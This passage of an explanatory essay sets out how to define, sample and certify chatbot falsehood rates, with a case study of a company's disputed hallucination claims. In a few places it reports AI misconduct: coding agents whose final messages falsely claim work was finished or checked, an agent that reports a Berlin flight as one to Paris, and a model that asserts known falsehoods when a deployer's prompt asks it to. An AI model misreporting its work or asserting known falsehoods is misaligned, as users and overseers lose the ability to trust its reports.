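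Training didn't solve the problem either. Moon trained one model to abstain according to the threshold. At a threshold of 0.75, it answered only 1 percent of questions, but when Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words" before the question, it answered more than 93 percent. An assessor should therefore test refusals with several wordings, because a system that declines doubtful questions in the test might answer them when a user phrases them differently.

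A developer can also apply the threshold outside the model, using software that withholds any answer whose estimated chance of being right is below it. Raising the threshold then never increases the number of questions the system answers, but the estimates may not carry over to new subjects. When Moon fitted them on one set of trivia questions and applied them to another at a threshold of 0.75, the system scored worse than if it had never answered.

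Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users rarely state a threshold, and that sorting replies into right, wrong and abstained is crude. Both limits matter because a certificate should describe ordinary use. It seems better to test a system with ordinary questions and publish the shares of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. Readers can then choose their own penalty for wrong answers. A hospital might deduct 9 points for each, and a quiz writer might deduct none.

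### What counts as a refusal

These shares depend on how the assessor recognises an abstention. Moon compared a language model that judged the whole reply with a program that searched the reply's first sentence for phrases such as "I don't know". For one of the models tested, the judge counted 20 percent of replies as abstentions and the program counted 1 percent. The certificate should give rules for the common cases, such as these for the question "When did the US first approve lisinopril?"

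| Reply | How to count it |
|---|---|
| "I don't know." | An abstention |
| "I think it was 1992." | A wrong answer, because it gives a date despite the hedge |
| "Some time in the 1980s." | A right answer, though a less exact one |
| "Nobody recorded the date." | A wrong answer, because it makes a false claim about the records |
| "Do you mean the drug or one of its brands?" | Neither yet: the assessor replies, then scores the next answer |
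| "I can't discuss medicines." | A refusal on grounds of policy, reported separately |

Policy refusals need their own row because they show what the developer allows rather than what the system knows, and they can change a score substantially. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* describes a test in which an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered the questions that Claude Fable 5 refused. Together they scored 93.18 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. When the testers counted the refusals as failures, the score fell to 55.56 percent and the rank from second to 94th. Both scores are correct, but a customer who buys access without the older model as a backup will get the lower one.

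### Long answers that leave something out

A long answer can refuse one part of a question and answer the rest. The user in the ibuprofen example asked whether the drug is safe to take and where it came from. The following three replies contain no falsehoods.

| Reply | Origin of the drug | Safety with lisinopril |
|---|---|---|
| "Boots developed it in Britain in the 1960s. I can't say whether it is safe with lisinopril, so ask a pharmacist." | Answered | Declined |
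| "Boots developed it in Britain in the 1960s." | Answered | Silent |
| "That's a great question, and it's wise to be careful with medicines." | Silent | Silent |

If the assessor labels whole responses, the first two could both count as answers, although neither tells the user whether ibuprofen is safe. It is better to label each part of the question as answered correctly, answered wrongly, declined or not addressed. The last two need separate labels because leaving out part of the answer is worse for the user than openly declining to give it. A user who reads "ask a pharmacist" knows that a question remains, but one who gets only the history may take the lack of a warning to mean that ibuprofen is safe.

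The third reply contains no checkable claims. Leaving such replies out of an average, instead of scoring them as zero, can change the result greatly. For the model that Amatya and colleagues trained with FAITH, leaving them out raised the average share of supported claims on general instructions from 0.101 to 0.781, so only about one reply in eight contained a checkable claim.

Empty replies don't affect a pooled rate per claim, because they add no claims and no falsehoods, but they do lower a rate per response. Suppose a system receives 100 factual questions, gives 40 empty replies, and states a falsehood in 6 of the other 60. The rate is 6 percent of all responses but 10 percent of those that contain a claim. The assessor should publish both rates, along with the share of empty replies.

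Some replies ought to be empty, such as replies to "thank you" or to a request for a poem. The assessor should identify these cases from the user's message, not the reply. Otherwise a system could remove a difficult question from the count by answering it vaguely.

### A usefulness floor

Publishing an answer rate beside every falsehood rate is the simplest protection against a system that passes by refusing or giving empty answers. A stricter protection is a usefulness floor, a minimum level of helpfulness required for certification.

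An answer rate seems essential for a certificate meant to inform buyers, and a floor on that rate is worth adding unless the system has an unusually narrow purpose. Evans and colleagues' standard of narrow truthfulness has no such floor and lets a system stay silent, and a regulator who only wants to prevent falsehoods may see nothing wrong with a cautious system that declines most questions. Buyers will notice if a chatbot is useless and can choose another, but they can't easily notice that a system declines the one question in 20 that matters most to them. They also can't compare two certified falsehood rates fairly if one system answered twice as many questions as the other.

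The certificate should require a minimum number of correct answers, not attempts. Suppose a system can correctly answer 70 of 100 questions and would decline the other 30. If the certificate requires 90 attempts, the system has to guess on 20 questions, and if a tenth of its guesses are right, it states 18 falsehoods it would otherwise have avoided. If the certificate requires 70 correct answers, the system can pass without guessing. For long answers, the certificate can require a minimum share of the necessary facts.

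The floor should depend on how hard the questions are. Neither model in OpenAI's comparison got even a quarter of the SimpleQA questions right, so a floor of 80 percent would have failed both. Many systems could reach that floor on everyday questions. An assessor could run the test on several existing systems, then set the floor a little below what most of them achieve.

The test should also include some questions that nobody can answer, such as the birthday of a private person who has never published it. Abstaining is the right response to these questions, so they should count toward the falsehood rate but not toward the floor. Otherwise a system would have to answer other questions correctly to make up for abstaining on these.

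## Measuring falsehoods per conversation and per user

The falsehood rates discussed so far describe single claims or responses. But a user's chance of reading a falsehood grows with every response, both within a conversation and when they come back for another. Four more rates measure this by counting sessions and exposures. A session is a conversation from the first user message to the last response, and an exposure is an occasion when the system shows a user a falsehood.

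Suppose a system has four users and ten sessions in a month. One user has five sessions, with two falsehoods in one session and one in another. A second user has a single session with three falsehoods, one of which the system repeats in two later responses. The other two users have four sessions between them and see no falsehoods.

| Rate | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of sessions with a falsehood | 3 of 10 sessions | 30% |
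| Falsehoods per session | 6 different falsehoods in 10 sessions | 0.6 |
| Share of users exposed in the month | 2 of 4 users | 50% |
| Exposures per user in the month | 8 exposures for 4 users | 2 |

The rates per user mean nothing without a period, because nearly every regular user will read a falsehood eventually.

### How small rates grow

If errors are independent, the formula that converts a falsehood rate per claim into a rate per response also converts the rate per response into rates per session and per user. The table shows the chance that a user reads at least one falsehood.

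| Responses with a falsehood | After 8 responses | After 100 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 34% | 99% | Nearly 100% |
| 1% | 7.7% | 63% | Nearly 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.08% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

If 5 percent of a system's responses contain a falsehood, users would therefore see at least one in about a third of eight-response sessions. The last row, one in 10,000, could describe severe falsehoods. At that rate, someone who reads 1,000 responses a year, or fewer than three a day, has a 9.5 percent chance of seeing a severe falsehood that year. If the system had 10 million such users, about 950,000 of them would see one each year. To keep that share below 1 percent, only about one in 100,000 responses could contain a severe falsehood.

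Errors can cluster within sessions as they do within responses, so these figures are only a guide.

### Averages over responses and over users

Suppose nine people send a system one message each, and each response has a 10 percent chance of containing a falsehood. A tenth person sends 91 messages, and each response has a 1 percent chance. On average, the system gives 0.9 false responses to the first nine people combined and 0.91 to the tenth, or 1.81 in 100 responses.

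| Question | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| How often does a response contain a falsehood? | 1.81 / 100 | 1.8% |
| What error rate does the average user face? | (9 × 10% + 1 × 1%) / 10 | 9.1% |
| What share of users will see a falsehood? | (9 × 10% + 1 × 60%) / 10 | 15% |
| How many false responses will the average user get? | 1.81 / 10 | 0.18 |

The heavy user has a 60 percent chance of seeing at least one falsehood in 91 independent responses. This user is the most likely to see a falsehood despite having the lowest error rate.

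An insurer estimating the total number of false responses would need the 1.8 percent figure. Someone about to try the system for the first time would learn more from the 9.1 percent, and a regulator who wants to know how many people the system misinforms would need the 15 percent. Occasional users might have a higher error rate because they phrase questions vaguely, for example, but heavy users could have the higher rate if they set harder tasks.

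The assessor's sampling method should match the rate being estimated. A random sample of responses would draw about 91 percent of them from the heavy user, which is appropriate for estimating the rate per response. To estimate the average user's error rate, the assessor should first pick users at random and then pick responses from each.

### Counting rules for long conversations

An assessor needs rules for counting falsehoods that continue from one response to the next. The rules below separate the number of different falsehoods from the number of times users see them.

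| Case | Falsehoods in the session | Exposures |
|---|---|---|
| The system states a falsehood and repeats it in a later response | One | Two |
| The system states a falsehood and corrects it in a later response | One | One |
| The user states a falsehood and the system asserts it too | One | One |
| The user states a falsehood and the system ignores it | None, but a missed correction | None |
| An agent's final report contains a false claim about its work | One | One |

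A falsehood that the system later corrects still counts as an exposure, because the user may have acted on it or left the conversation before the correction came. The certificate should still include the share of falsehoods that the system corrected and how often the user had to object first.

If a system corrects a draft before the user sees it, only the final text counts. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) examines a system that checks and rewrites its own answers. The system fully corrected 38 of the 59 real errors in an audited sample. But the checker also rejected some correct claims, and the system rewrote 15 of them into errors. Corrections introduced 17 of the 49 errors in the final answers. An assessor should therefore check corrections like any other claims.

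Falsehoods that come from the user are harder to assign. Suppose someone asks for a speech about ibuprofen and wrongly says that British sales began in 1974. If the speech repeats the date, the system has stated a falsehood to the user's future audience, and the assessor should count it. If the speech omits the date, the system has stated nothing false, although it could have corrected the user.

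Existing scoring rules tend to combine asserting a falsehood with failing to correct one. On the five-point scale in *Don't ‘Well, Actually’ Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026), an answer gets the lowest score if it reinforces the user's false claim or ignores it and talks about something else. The rule in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) fails a model for agreeing with the user, suggesting that both sides could be right, or leaving a well-known error unchallenged. It allows the model to ask for the user's source if the model doesn't endorse the claim. These rules suit a test of how well systems correct users, but a falsehood rate should count only the falsehoods a system asserts.

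Missed corrections should have their own rate because they seem to be common. In *Knowing but Not Correcting*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 300 false claims, each first on its own and then as part of a routine task. The task prompts also discouraged unsolicited comments.

| Model | Corrected the claim alone | Corrected it within a task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 96.3% | 10.0% |
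| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.0% | 13.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.0% | 68.3% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 98.7% | 79.7% |

The researchers tried up to ten task wordings per claim, so a single request might have less effect than these figures suggest. Even so, a system that does well on isolated questions may accept many of its users' mistakes in ordinary work.

A user may also repeat the same mistake. *FPCO-Dialog* (2026) measures how often models correct a repeated error in ten-turn conversations about images. For a certificate, one clear correction should be enough, but if the system later asserts the false claim, that counts as a falsehood.

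Agents can take hundreds of steps before they report to the user. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a flight from London to Paris. The agent searches for flights to Berlin instead and reports one as a flight to Paris. The wrong search is the original error, and a developer needs to find it. But the user sees only the report, so the assessor should count the false claim there.

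A rate per response gives an agent's report on a day's work the same weight as a one-line answer, so the certificate should also include the share of completed tasks with a false final report. OpenAI already tests coding agents for misleading final messages, including false claims to have finished or checked something. In these tests, GPT-5.6 Sol produced misleading messages at four times the rate of GPT-6 Astra at maximum reasoning effort. OpenAI chose tasks likely to produce such messages, so neither model's rate describes ordinary use.

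### Whether errors build up

In several recent tests, models made more errors as a conversation went on, though the pattern varied with the subject. For *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) wrote 950 opening questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. After each of the tested model's first two answers, another model asked a follow-up question. The researchers checked up to five claims from each answer, except in programming, where they judged whole answers. They counted a claim as a hallucination if the source it cited didn't exist or didn't fully support it.

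Hallucination rates rose over the three turns in law, research and medicine but fell in programming. Fan and colleagues attribute the fall to follow-up questions that narrowed the task, and they think models in the other subjects built on their own earlier mistakes. In the research conversations, 3.7 to 20.5 percent of the wrong references in a model's first answer reappeared later, depending on the model. GPT-5.2 had the highest share, with 34 of 166.

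These hallucination rates also count true claims with bad citations, so they are not falsehood rates. The overall averages, such as 30.2 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, also combine per-claim rates with a per-response rate for programming.

In *KnowMT-Bench*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested more directly whether earlier mistakes cause later ones. They used 801 questions about medicine, finance and law, each at the end of a conversation of two to five turns. The models wrote their own earlier answers, and the researchers scored only the final answer. Most models contradicted the reference answers more in conversation than when asked the final question alone.

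The researchers then changed the conversation history. For 100 finance questions, they replaced a small model's earlier answers with accurate ones written by people. The model's final answers were more accurate than when it answered the questions alone. In another experiment, they inserted different material into the turn before each of 85 questions that GPT-4o could answer well. Errors on the same subject harmed its answers much more than unrelated errors or unrelated true statements did. Conversation length had no clear effect on hallucination.

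This suggests that wrong answers early in a conversation help cause later ones, and that developers can reduce the effect. When the small model searched for sources before every answer, its hallucination score in conversations fell from 3.82 to 2.01, where lower is better. But a test that scores only the last answer can't produce a rate per session, because it misses falsehoods in earlier answers.

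Users' suggestions can also lead a model to give wrong answers. *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on three sets of clinical questions. Each conversation began with a choice between the right answer and a wrong one. Every later turn offered another wrong answer, and the model could keep its choice or switch. The score was the percentage of questions on which the model chose correctly at every turn, so the remainder is the percentage of conversations with at least one wrong choice.

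Depending on the question set, 14 or 16 of the 17 models did worse when they saw the options in stages than when they saw them all at once. GPT-5.2 lost only 2.3 percentage points on cases from medical journals. But when the researchers removed the right answer, so that the model should have kept choosing "none of the above", its score fell by 29.5 points. An assessor who tests abstention only with single questions would miss this drop. The staged test ends at the first wrong choice, so it doesn't show how long errors last.

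*TurnBench-MS* (2025) gives some evidence, from a multi-round reasoning task, that errors persist. After a wrong conclusion, a model had a 65 to 70 percent chance of being wrong in the next round, and the chance approached 100 percent by the fifth. Some of this may be due to difficult puzzles, which produce wrong conclusions in every round, rather than to the first mistake.

Persistence affects the four rates differently. Suppose the first response in a session has a 5 percent chance of containing a falsehood, and each later response has a 5 percent chance after a correct response and a 65 percent chance after a false one. Over eight responses, 34 percent of sessions contain a falsehood, the same share as without persistence, because persistence matters only after the first error. The average number of false responses per session doubles from 0.4 without persistence to about 0.8, and the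 rate per response rises from 5 to 10.2 percent. An assessor who put that higher rate into the independence formula would predict falsehoods in 58 percent of sessions. The assessor should therefore count the affected sessions directly.

### What content moderation can teach

Social media companies have measured exposure to harmful posts for years. Facebook (2019) defined prevalence as the share of all views that go to content that breaks its rules. Facebook samples views, so a post with a million views is a million times more likely to enter the sample than a post with one. Facebook compared measuring prevalence to measuring the concentration of pollutants in the air.

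YouTube's violative view rate works similarly. In *YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology*, Barnett (2021) defines a view as one person watching a video for any length of time. Software scores videos by how likely they are to break the rules and sorts the views into five groups, including one for videos without a score. YouTube randomly samples views from each group, taking more from the riskier ones, and trained reviewers check the videos. YouTube then weights each group's result by the group's share of all views, so the extra sampling doesn't inflate the rate. For early 2021, the estimate was 0.18 percent of views, give or take 0.01 percentage points.

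An assessor could sample chatbot responses in the same way, taking more from risky subjects such as medicine. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026) describes a daily version in which a language model labels the samples and is tested against examples with known labels. But most chatbot responses have a single reader, so each needs its own check, whereas one label for a video covers all its views.

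These rates also change when the rules change or reviewers get better at applying them. Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes* reports that a stricter policy on gambling in 2025 slightly raised YouTube's rate. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024*, the measured prevalence of violent content on Facebook rose because reviewers had become better at recognising it. As with a new claim extractor, an assessor who improves the fact-checking should run some old responses through the new method before saying that the system got worse.

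Critics of these measures also want figures per person. Motyl, Allen and colleagues (2024) note in *Making Social Media Safer Requires Meaningful Transparency* that Instagram reported a prevalence below 0.05 percent for content about suicide and self-injury, although a typical user can see thousands of posts a month. At 0.05 percent, someone who sees 2,000 posts would see one such post on average. Motyl and colleagues ask companies to publish the total number of exposures, the number of people exposed, and the number exposed heavily. A chatbot certificate could include the same three figures for falsehoods, since an average of two exposures per user could mean two for everyone, or 200 for one user in a hundred and none for everyone else.

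Surveys can measure some harms per person. According to Tansa's *Uploaded and Re-Uploaded*, an internal Instagram survey found that 13 percent of users aged 13 to 15 had received an unwanted sexual advance in the past week. Surveys would work badly for falsehoods, because people who believe a falsehood don't know they have anything to report.

### Shared falsehoods and belief

Suppose a system writes a million responses before an election. In one case, it gives 10,000 users the same wrong deadline for registering to vote. In another, it tells each of 10,000 users a different falsehood. Both cases have 10,000 exposures and a rate of 1 percent per response, but their effects could be very different.

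Each person who believes the wrong deadline may lose one vote, which a severity grade could reflect, but 10,000 lost votes could decide the election. Users who compare their answers will also see the same deadline, and may trust it more. However, the developer can correct a shared falsehood once and warn everyone who saw it, while 10,000 separate falsehoods are much harder to find and fix.

The rate per response and the number of exposures should count the two cases equally, since both measure how often users see falsehoods. The assessor can show the difference by grouping false claims that have the same meaning and publishing the most common claim's share of exposures. In either case, about ten responses in a random sample of 1,000 would contain a falsehood, and grouping them would show whether all ten give the same wrong deadline or each contains a different falsehood.

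A stricter definition would count an exposure only if the user believed the falsehood or acted on it. The rate would then reflect harm more closely, because a user who immediately recognises a mistake may lose nothing. But the assessor would have to question users soon after they read each falsehood, and asking whether they believed it might make them doubt it. The rate would also depend on the audience. A system used by pharmacists would have a lower rate because of their expertise, and the rate would rise if the developer sold the same system to the public.

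It seems better to count every falsehood the system shows, whether or not users believe it, just as YouTube counts a view whatever the viewer thinks of the video. The assessor can study belief separately by showing volunteers a sample of the falsehoods mixed with true claims and asking which they would rely on. If volunteers believe 80 percent of one system's falsehoods and 40 percent of another's, buyers should know that, even if the two systems have the same exposure rate.

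### Privacy and access to data

Measuring a rate per user requires more private data than measuring a rate per response, because someone has to link a person's conversations over weeks or months. Those conversations may cover illnesses, debts and family disputes. The developer usually holds the only records, and even the developer may be unable to recognise one person with two accounts or recover deleted conversations.

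Outside reviewers of social media companies have had limited access. Barnett, whose review Google commissioned and paid for, worked from descriptions of the method without seeing the underlying data or code. Facebook's *Exploring feedback from data and governance experts* (2019) explains that a group of experts who reviewed the company's measures also lacked unrestricted access to its systems, partly to protect users' privacy. Reviewers with such limited access can find flaws in a method, but they can't confirm that the company applied a good one correctly.

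Outsiders can instead write their own test conversations, but the rate they measure may then depend on what they choose to ask. CSMR's *Assessment of Discoverability Metrics for Harmful Content* describes the same problem in social media search. Outside testers don't have the platforms' search logs, so they have to pick their own queries, and their choice can strongly affect how much harmful content they find. Invented conversations also don't show how many messages real users send, which an assessor needs to calculate any rate per user.

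Developers can use their own staff's conversations more easily than their customers'. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI simulated the model's behaviour on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. It warns that the results are less informative about outside customers, who use the model differently.

As a reasonable compromise, the assessor could choose the sampling method and run the checks inside the developer's systems. Only totals would leave those systems, such as the number of users sampled, how many responses each received, and how many of those contained a falsehood. The assessor would also need permission to read randomly selected conversations, with names removed, to test the automatic checker. Users who agree to share their full history could provide another check, although they may differ from those who refuse.

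For ordinary falsehoods, the assessor could follow a few hundred users for a week and check every response they receive. This wouldn't work for a severe falsehood that appears once in 10,000 responses. Following 1,000 heavy users for a year would mean checking about a million responses, so the assessor would have to use a smaller sample to estimate the share of users exposed. The certificate should label that figure as an estimate and state how far the estimate assumes errors are independent.

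## Writing the definition down and reading other people's

The falsehood rate of the ten statements about ibuprofen can range from 14 to 100 percent, depending on the rules. In the table below, each of the first six rows counts one more kind of statement as false. The table leaves out statement 7, the advice to take paracetamol, and treats every other statement as a single claim.

| What counts as a falsehood | Statements counted | Denominator | Rate |
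|---|---|---|---|
| Only severe falsehoods | 4 | 7 claims | 14% |
| Any plain falsehood | 3 and 4 | 7 claims | 29% |
| Also partly true claims | 3, 4 and 9 | 7 claims | 43% |
| Also hedged falsehoods | 3, 4, 5 and 9 | 8 claims | 50% |
| Also unverifiable claims | 3, 4, 5, 6 and 9 | 9 claims | 56% |
| Also misleading truths | 3, 4, 5, 6, 8 and 9 | 9 claims | 67% |
| Any response with a falsehood | The whole answer | 1 response | 100% |

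The denominator grows when the rules cover hedged and unverifiable claims, because statements 5 and 6 are then counted. Covering more claims doesn't always raise the rate. If the US had approved lisinopril in 1992, statement 5 would be true, and including it would lower the rate from 3 of 7 to 3 of 8, or 37.5 percent. An assessor therefore can't tell whether such a rule is strict without knowing what kinds of claims the system makes.

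None of the rows matches the rules that seem best for most certificates. Under those rules, 4 of the 11 claims are false (36 percent) and one is undecided (9 percent).

### Two model definitions

The first definition is for a general chatbot. The product, Larch, is invented, and an assessor could choose other limits.

> The assessor fixed this definition on 1 February 2027, before collecting any responses. It covers Larch 4.2 with its standard instructions, default settings and web search on. The population is all responses to the public in English in March 2027, each with equal weight. The main unit is the claim, as listed by version 2 of the assessor's published extractor. Every claim about the world is eligible, including hedged claims, claims about Larch's own actions, and the most specific fact that a piece of advice implies. Requested fiction, value judgements and predictions that nobody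 can settle by the end of June are not eligible. The reference standard is the assessor's dated list of sources for each subject, and two people review every contradicted claim and a random sample of the rest. A contradicted claim counts as one falsehood, hedged or not, and a correctly rounded number counts as true. The summary has four rates, each with an upper limit: contradicted claims (1 percent of eligible claims), undecided claims (5 percent of eligible claims), critical falsehoods (1 in 10,000 eligible claims) and responses with any falsehood (10 percent of responses). Larch must also supply at least 80 percent of the necessary facts on a separate set of 500 questions.

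The second is for an assistant that answers patients' questions about their medicines.

> The assessor fixed this definition on 1 February 2027, before collecting any responses. It covers Larch Health 2.1 with its standard instructions and access to the national prescribing guide. The population is all responses in March 2027 to patients' questions about their own medicines. The unit is the response. Eligible statements are those a patient could act on, such as whether to take, combine or stop a medicine, how much to take, and how soon to seek help. The reference standard is the prescribing guide or, where it has no answer, the majority view of three independent pharmacists. A response fails if the standard contradicts or does not support even one eligible statement, hedged or not. It also fails if it omits a warning that the pharmacists listed after reading only the question. The summary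 is the share of responses that fail, which must be below 1 in 1,000 both for all patients and for those who take five or more medicines. Larch Health must also correctly answer at least 90 percent of the questions that the guide covers.

The definitions differ mainly because patients may act on what they read. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) criticises most medical evaluations for defining a hallucination as a factual error, which treats all errors as equally severe. It argues that harm often depends more on whether someone can act on the content, as with unsupported treatment instructions and cues about urgency. Under the medical definition, launch dates don't count, but a response fails if it contains one unsupported instruction, even if nobody has shown the instruction to be false. The certificate should therefore call the result a failure rate, not a falsehood rate.

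If unsupported statements fail, an assistant would fail for making a correct claim before the guide included it, even if it was as right as Marshall and Warren were about ulcers. That seems acceptable for a product that patients use without a doctor, but it would be a poor rule for a research tool.

A developer would have an incentive to fix different errors in the ibuprofen answer under each definition. Correcting the three historical mistakes (statements 3 and 5 and the claim that Adams worked alone) would lower the general rate from 4 of 11 claims to 1 of 11, but the answer would still fail the medical test. Replacing statement 4 with a proper warning about lisinopril would let the answer pass the medical test but leave the general rate at about 3 of 11.

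Neither definition includes a sample size, which is part of the estimator. But the limits determine roughly how much checking the assessor has to do. To be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 responses fail, the assessor needs about 3,000 randomly chosen responses with no failures. If that sample includes few patients who take five or more medicines, the assessor needs about 3,000 more from that group, also with no failures.

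### Published rates against the seven parts

Few published rates are defined this fully. OpenAI's GPT-5 card of August 2025 gives figures for ordinary ChatGPT use and, separately, for long answers to questions from public benchmarks. For the GPT-6 Astra card of September 2026, OpenAI tested the model on ChatGPT conversations in which users of earlier models had flagged factual errors. Pieces Technologies (2023), a Dallas company whose software writes summaries about hospital patients, announced a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 0.1 percent. The table shows how fully each announcement or card section on hallucinations defines its rate.

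| Part | GPT-5, long answers | GPT-6 Astra, flagged conversations | Pieces, hospital summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | Named models, with and without web search | Named models; web search not mentioned | No version named |
| Population | Prompts from public benchmarks | Conversations with a flagged error | More than 1 million summaries |
| Unit | Claim | Response | Probably the summary |
| Eligible statements | Claims relevant to the prompt | Not given | Not given |
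| Reference standard | OpenAI o3 with web search | Not given | Not given |
| Scoring rule | True, false or unsure; effect of "unsure" not given | Any error counts | Only "severe" errors, not defined |
| Summary | Average rate per claim | Share of responses | One overall rate |

In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI states clearly that the test population is conversations chosen because they were especially likely to produce hallucinations. It expects much higher error rates on them than in ordinary use and warns readers not to treat the results as production rates. It reports that GPT-6 Astra made "substantially fewer" errors than GPT-5.6 Sol.

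However, choosing conversations this way can favour a new model. Suppose an old and a new model each answer 10 percent of questions wrongly, but tend to fail on different ones. A tester collects 100 questions on which users flagged an error by the old model and puts them to both models again. The old model might get 60 wrong and the new one only 15. The new model would appear to make a quarter as many errors, although the two are equally accurate overall. The size of this effect in OpenAI's test depends on how many of the flagged errors came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which the section doesn't report.

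*Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, less sycophancy* (2026) explains that the company has no single hallucination rate and measures several things separately, including factual errors, invented file contents or tools, whether the model corrects a user's false premise, and whether it contradicts its own stated belief under pressure. A 92% honesty rate doesn't mean that 8% of the model's claims are false, partly because an honest system can still state falsehoods it believes.

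In July 2026, Anthropic reported "a surprising number of cases" in which Claude Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. Some of those answers may have been correct, and a correct one would lower an honesty score without adding to the falsehood rate.

Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.1 on factual questions that it had to answer without looking anything up. The results show how often the model guesses from memory, but buyers who use it with web search need a different rate. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.1 more often went along with system prompts (instructions from the business that deploys the model) asking it to assert claims it knew to be false, when it judged the harm to be low. The model's falsehood rate could therefore be higher under a business's own instructions than under the standard ones an assessor used.

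By November, Anthropic had released a successor. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. They need separate certificates, or at least separate answer rates, because safeguards can change which questions get an answer and which model gives it. According to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, Artificial Analysis found that the earlier Fable 5 fell back on the older Claude Opus 4.8 for about 8 percent of the tasks in Artificial Analysis's main index, and included those answers in Fable's score. If 5 percent of Fable 5's own answers and 20 percent of Opus 4.8's contained a falsehood, the combined rate would be 0.92 × 5 + 0.08 × 20, or 6.2 percent. This is the right rate for a customer who gets both models, and the certificate should name both.

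Artificial Analysis reports a 4 percent hallucination rate for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but that is a percentage of only the questions the model didn't answer correctly, which were apparently more than half. If it answered 45 of every 100 correctly, it gave about 2 wrong answers and either declined the other 53 or got them only partly right. That is an impressive record for avoiding falsehoods on hard questions, but a buyer who saw only the 4 percent wouldn't know how many questions went unanswered. The rate also comes from short test questions, so it doesn't measure how many false claims Argon makes in a long answer to an ordinary user.

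### The Pieces Technologies settlement

Pieces later advertised a much lower "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000. In September 2024, the Office of the Texas Attorney General announced a settlement over that claim. Its investigation concluded that the company's figures were "likely inaccurate" and may have deceived hospitals. At least four major Texas hospitals had been giving Pieces their patients' data in real time.

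The claim leaves out what the 100,000 are. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that Pieces had recently announced a total of more than 5.4 million summaries. The next table shows how many severe errors the advertised rate would allow in that many summaries. The numbers of claims and words per summary are guesses.

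| Unit | Number in 5.4 million summaries | Severe errors at 1 per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | 5.4 million | 54 |
| Claim, at 20 per summary | 108 million | 1,080 |
| Word, at 200 per summary | 1.08 billion | 10,800 |

Pieces Technologies probably meant its advertised rate of 1 in 100,000 to apply to summaries, since its chief executive said in 2023 that the company was on track for less than one severe error per million summaries. A patient's risk would be higher, because the company reported about a million summaries for 72,000 patients, or 14 each. At the advertised rate, about one patient in 7,000 would have a summary with a severe error.

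The severity grades are uncertain too. Fierce Healthcare describes separate claims about "critical" and "severe" hallucinations, and gives the critical rate as less than 0.001 percent (1 per 100,000). A hospital would need to know where Pieces drew the line between the two.

A rate this low is also hard to verify. For 95 percent confidence, someone would have to check about 300,000 randomly chosen summaries and find no severe errors. In its 2023 announcement, the company doesn't say how many summaries anyone checked. It mentions that clinicians made few edits, but they can't correct errors they don't notice.

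The HIPAA Journal's *Texas Attorney General Resolves Investigation of GenAI Healthcare Technology Firm* sets out what Pieces agreed to do. When the company advertises a metric or benchmark, it has to disclose clearly and conspicuously what the metric means and how the company calculated it. It must also give customers documentation of

- the types of data and models behind its products
- the products' intended uses
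- known or reasonably knowable limitations and risks to patients and clinicians
- misuses that could make errors or harm more likely.

The agreement lasts five years, though the attorney general can end it after one, and it includes no financial penalty.

Pieces denies any wrongdoing and says it stated its rate accurately. It told The HIPAA Journal that the agreement concerns only how it reports hallucination rates under its own severity classification, and that no industry-wide classification exists for hospital summaries. The lack of a common standard is a fair defence against the charge that Pieces used the wrong grades, but it also means that hospitals couldn't know what "severe" meant unless the company told them. A rate can be accurate under a company's own grades and still mislead a hospital that defines "severe" differently.

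The disclosure rule comes close to requiring Pieces to publish its estimand and estimator. It doesn't set a maximum error rate or require a particular denominator, so Pieces could comply by publishing a lenient definition. A hospital could then see that the definition was lenient and ask for a different rate.

### Signs of a definition chosen to flatter

A developer can pass a test by combining exclusions that each sound reasonable. Suppose 50 of a system's 1,000 claims are false, a rate of 5 percent. The system hedged 100 of the claims, including 20 of the false ones. If the developer leaves out hedged claims, 30 of 900 are false, or 3.3 percent. If the developer then counts only errors it considers major, and 6 of the 30 qualify, the rate falls to 0.7 percent, and the system meets a 1 percent limit with the same answers as before.

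An unnamed denominator is the easiest warning sign to spot, but a relative improvement can also hide the denominator. According to Claimer's *Public evidence library*, OpenAI announced in 2026 that GPT-5.5 Instant produced 52.5 percent fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes prompts in medicine, law and finance. That could mean a fall from 20 to 9.5 percent of claims, or from 2 to 0.95 percent. If "fewer" means the number of false claims rather than their share, shorter answers could explain part of the improvement. Readers need the starting and final rates, with their units.

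Comparisons between different units deserve the same suspicion. When Pieces Technologies announced its rate in 2023, it mentioned studies in which as many as 10 percent of patients' medical records contained serious factual errors. A full record is usually much longer than a summary, so it has more room for errors. "Serious" in those studies also may not mean the same thing as "severe" in Pieces's rate.

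Unreported exclusions are harder to detect because the rate doesn't show that any claims are missing. In the GPT-5 test of long answers, the grader could mark a claim true, false or unsure, but OpenAI didn't explain in its description how the unsure claims affected the rate. If 3 percent of claims were false and 7 percent unsure, the reported rate could be anything from 3 to 10 percent. A reader can ask for the number of claims at each stage and check that the supported, contradicted, undecided and excluded claims add up to the total extracted.

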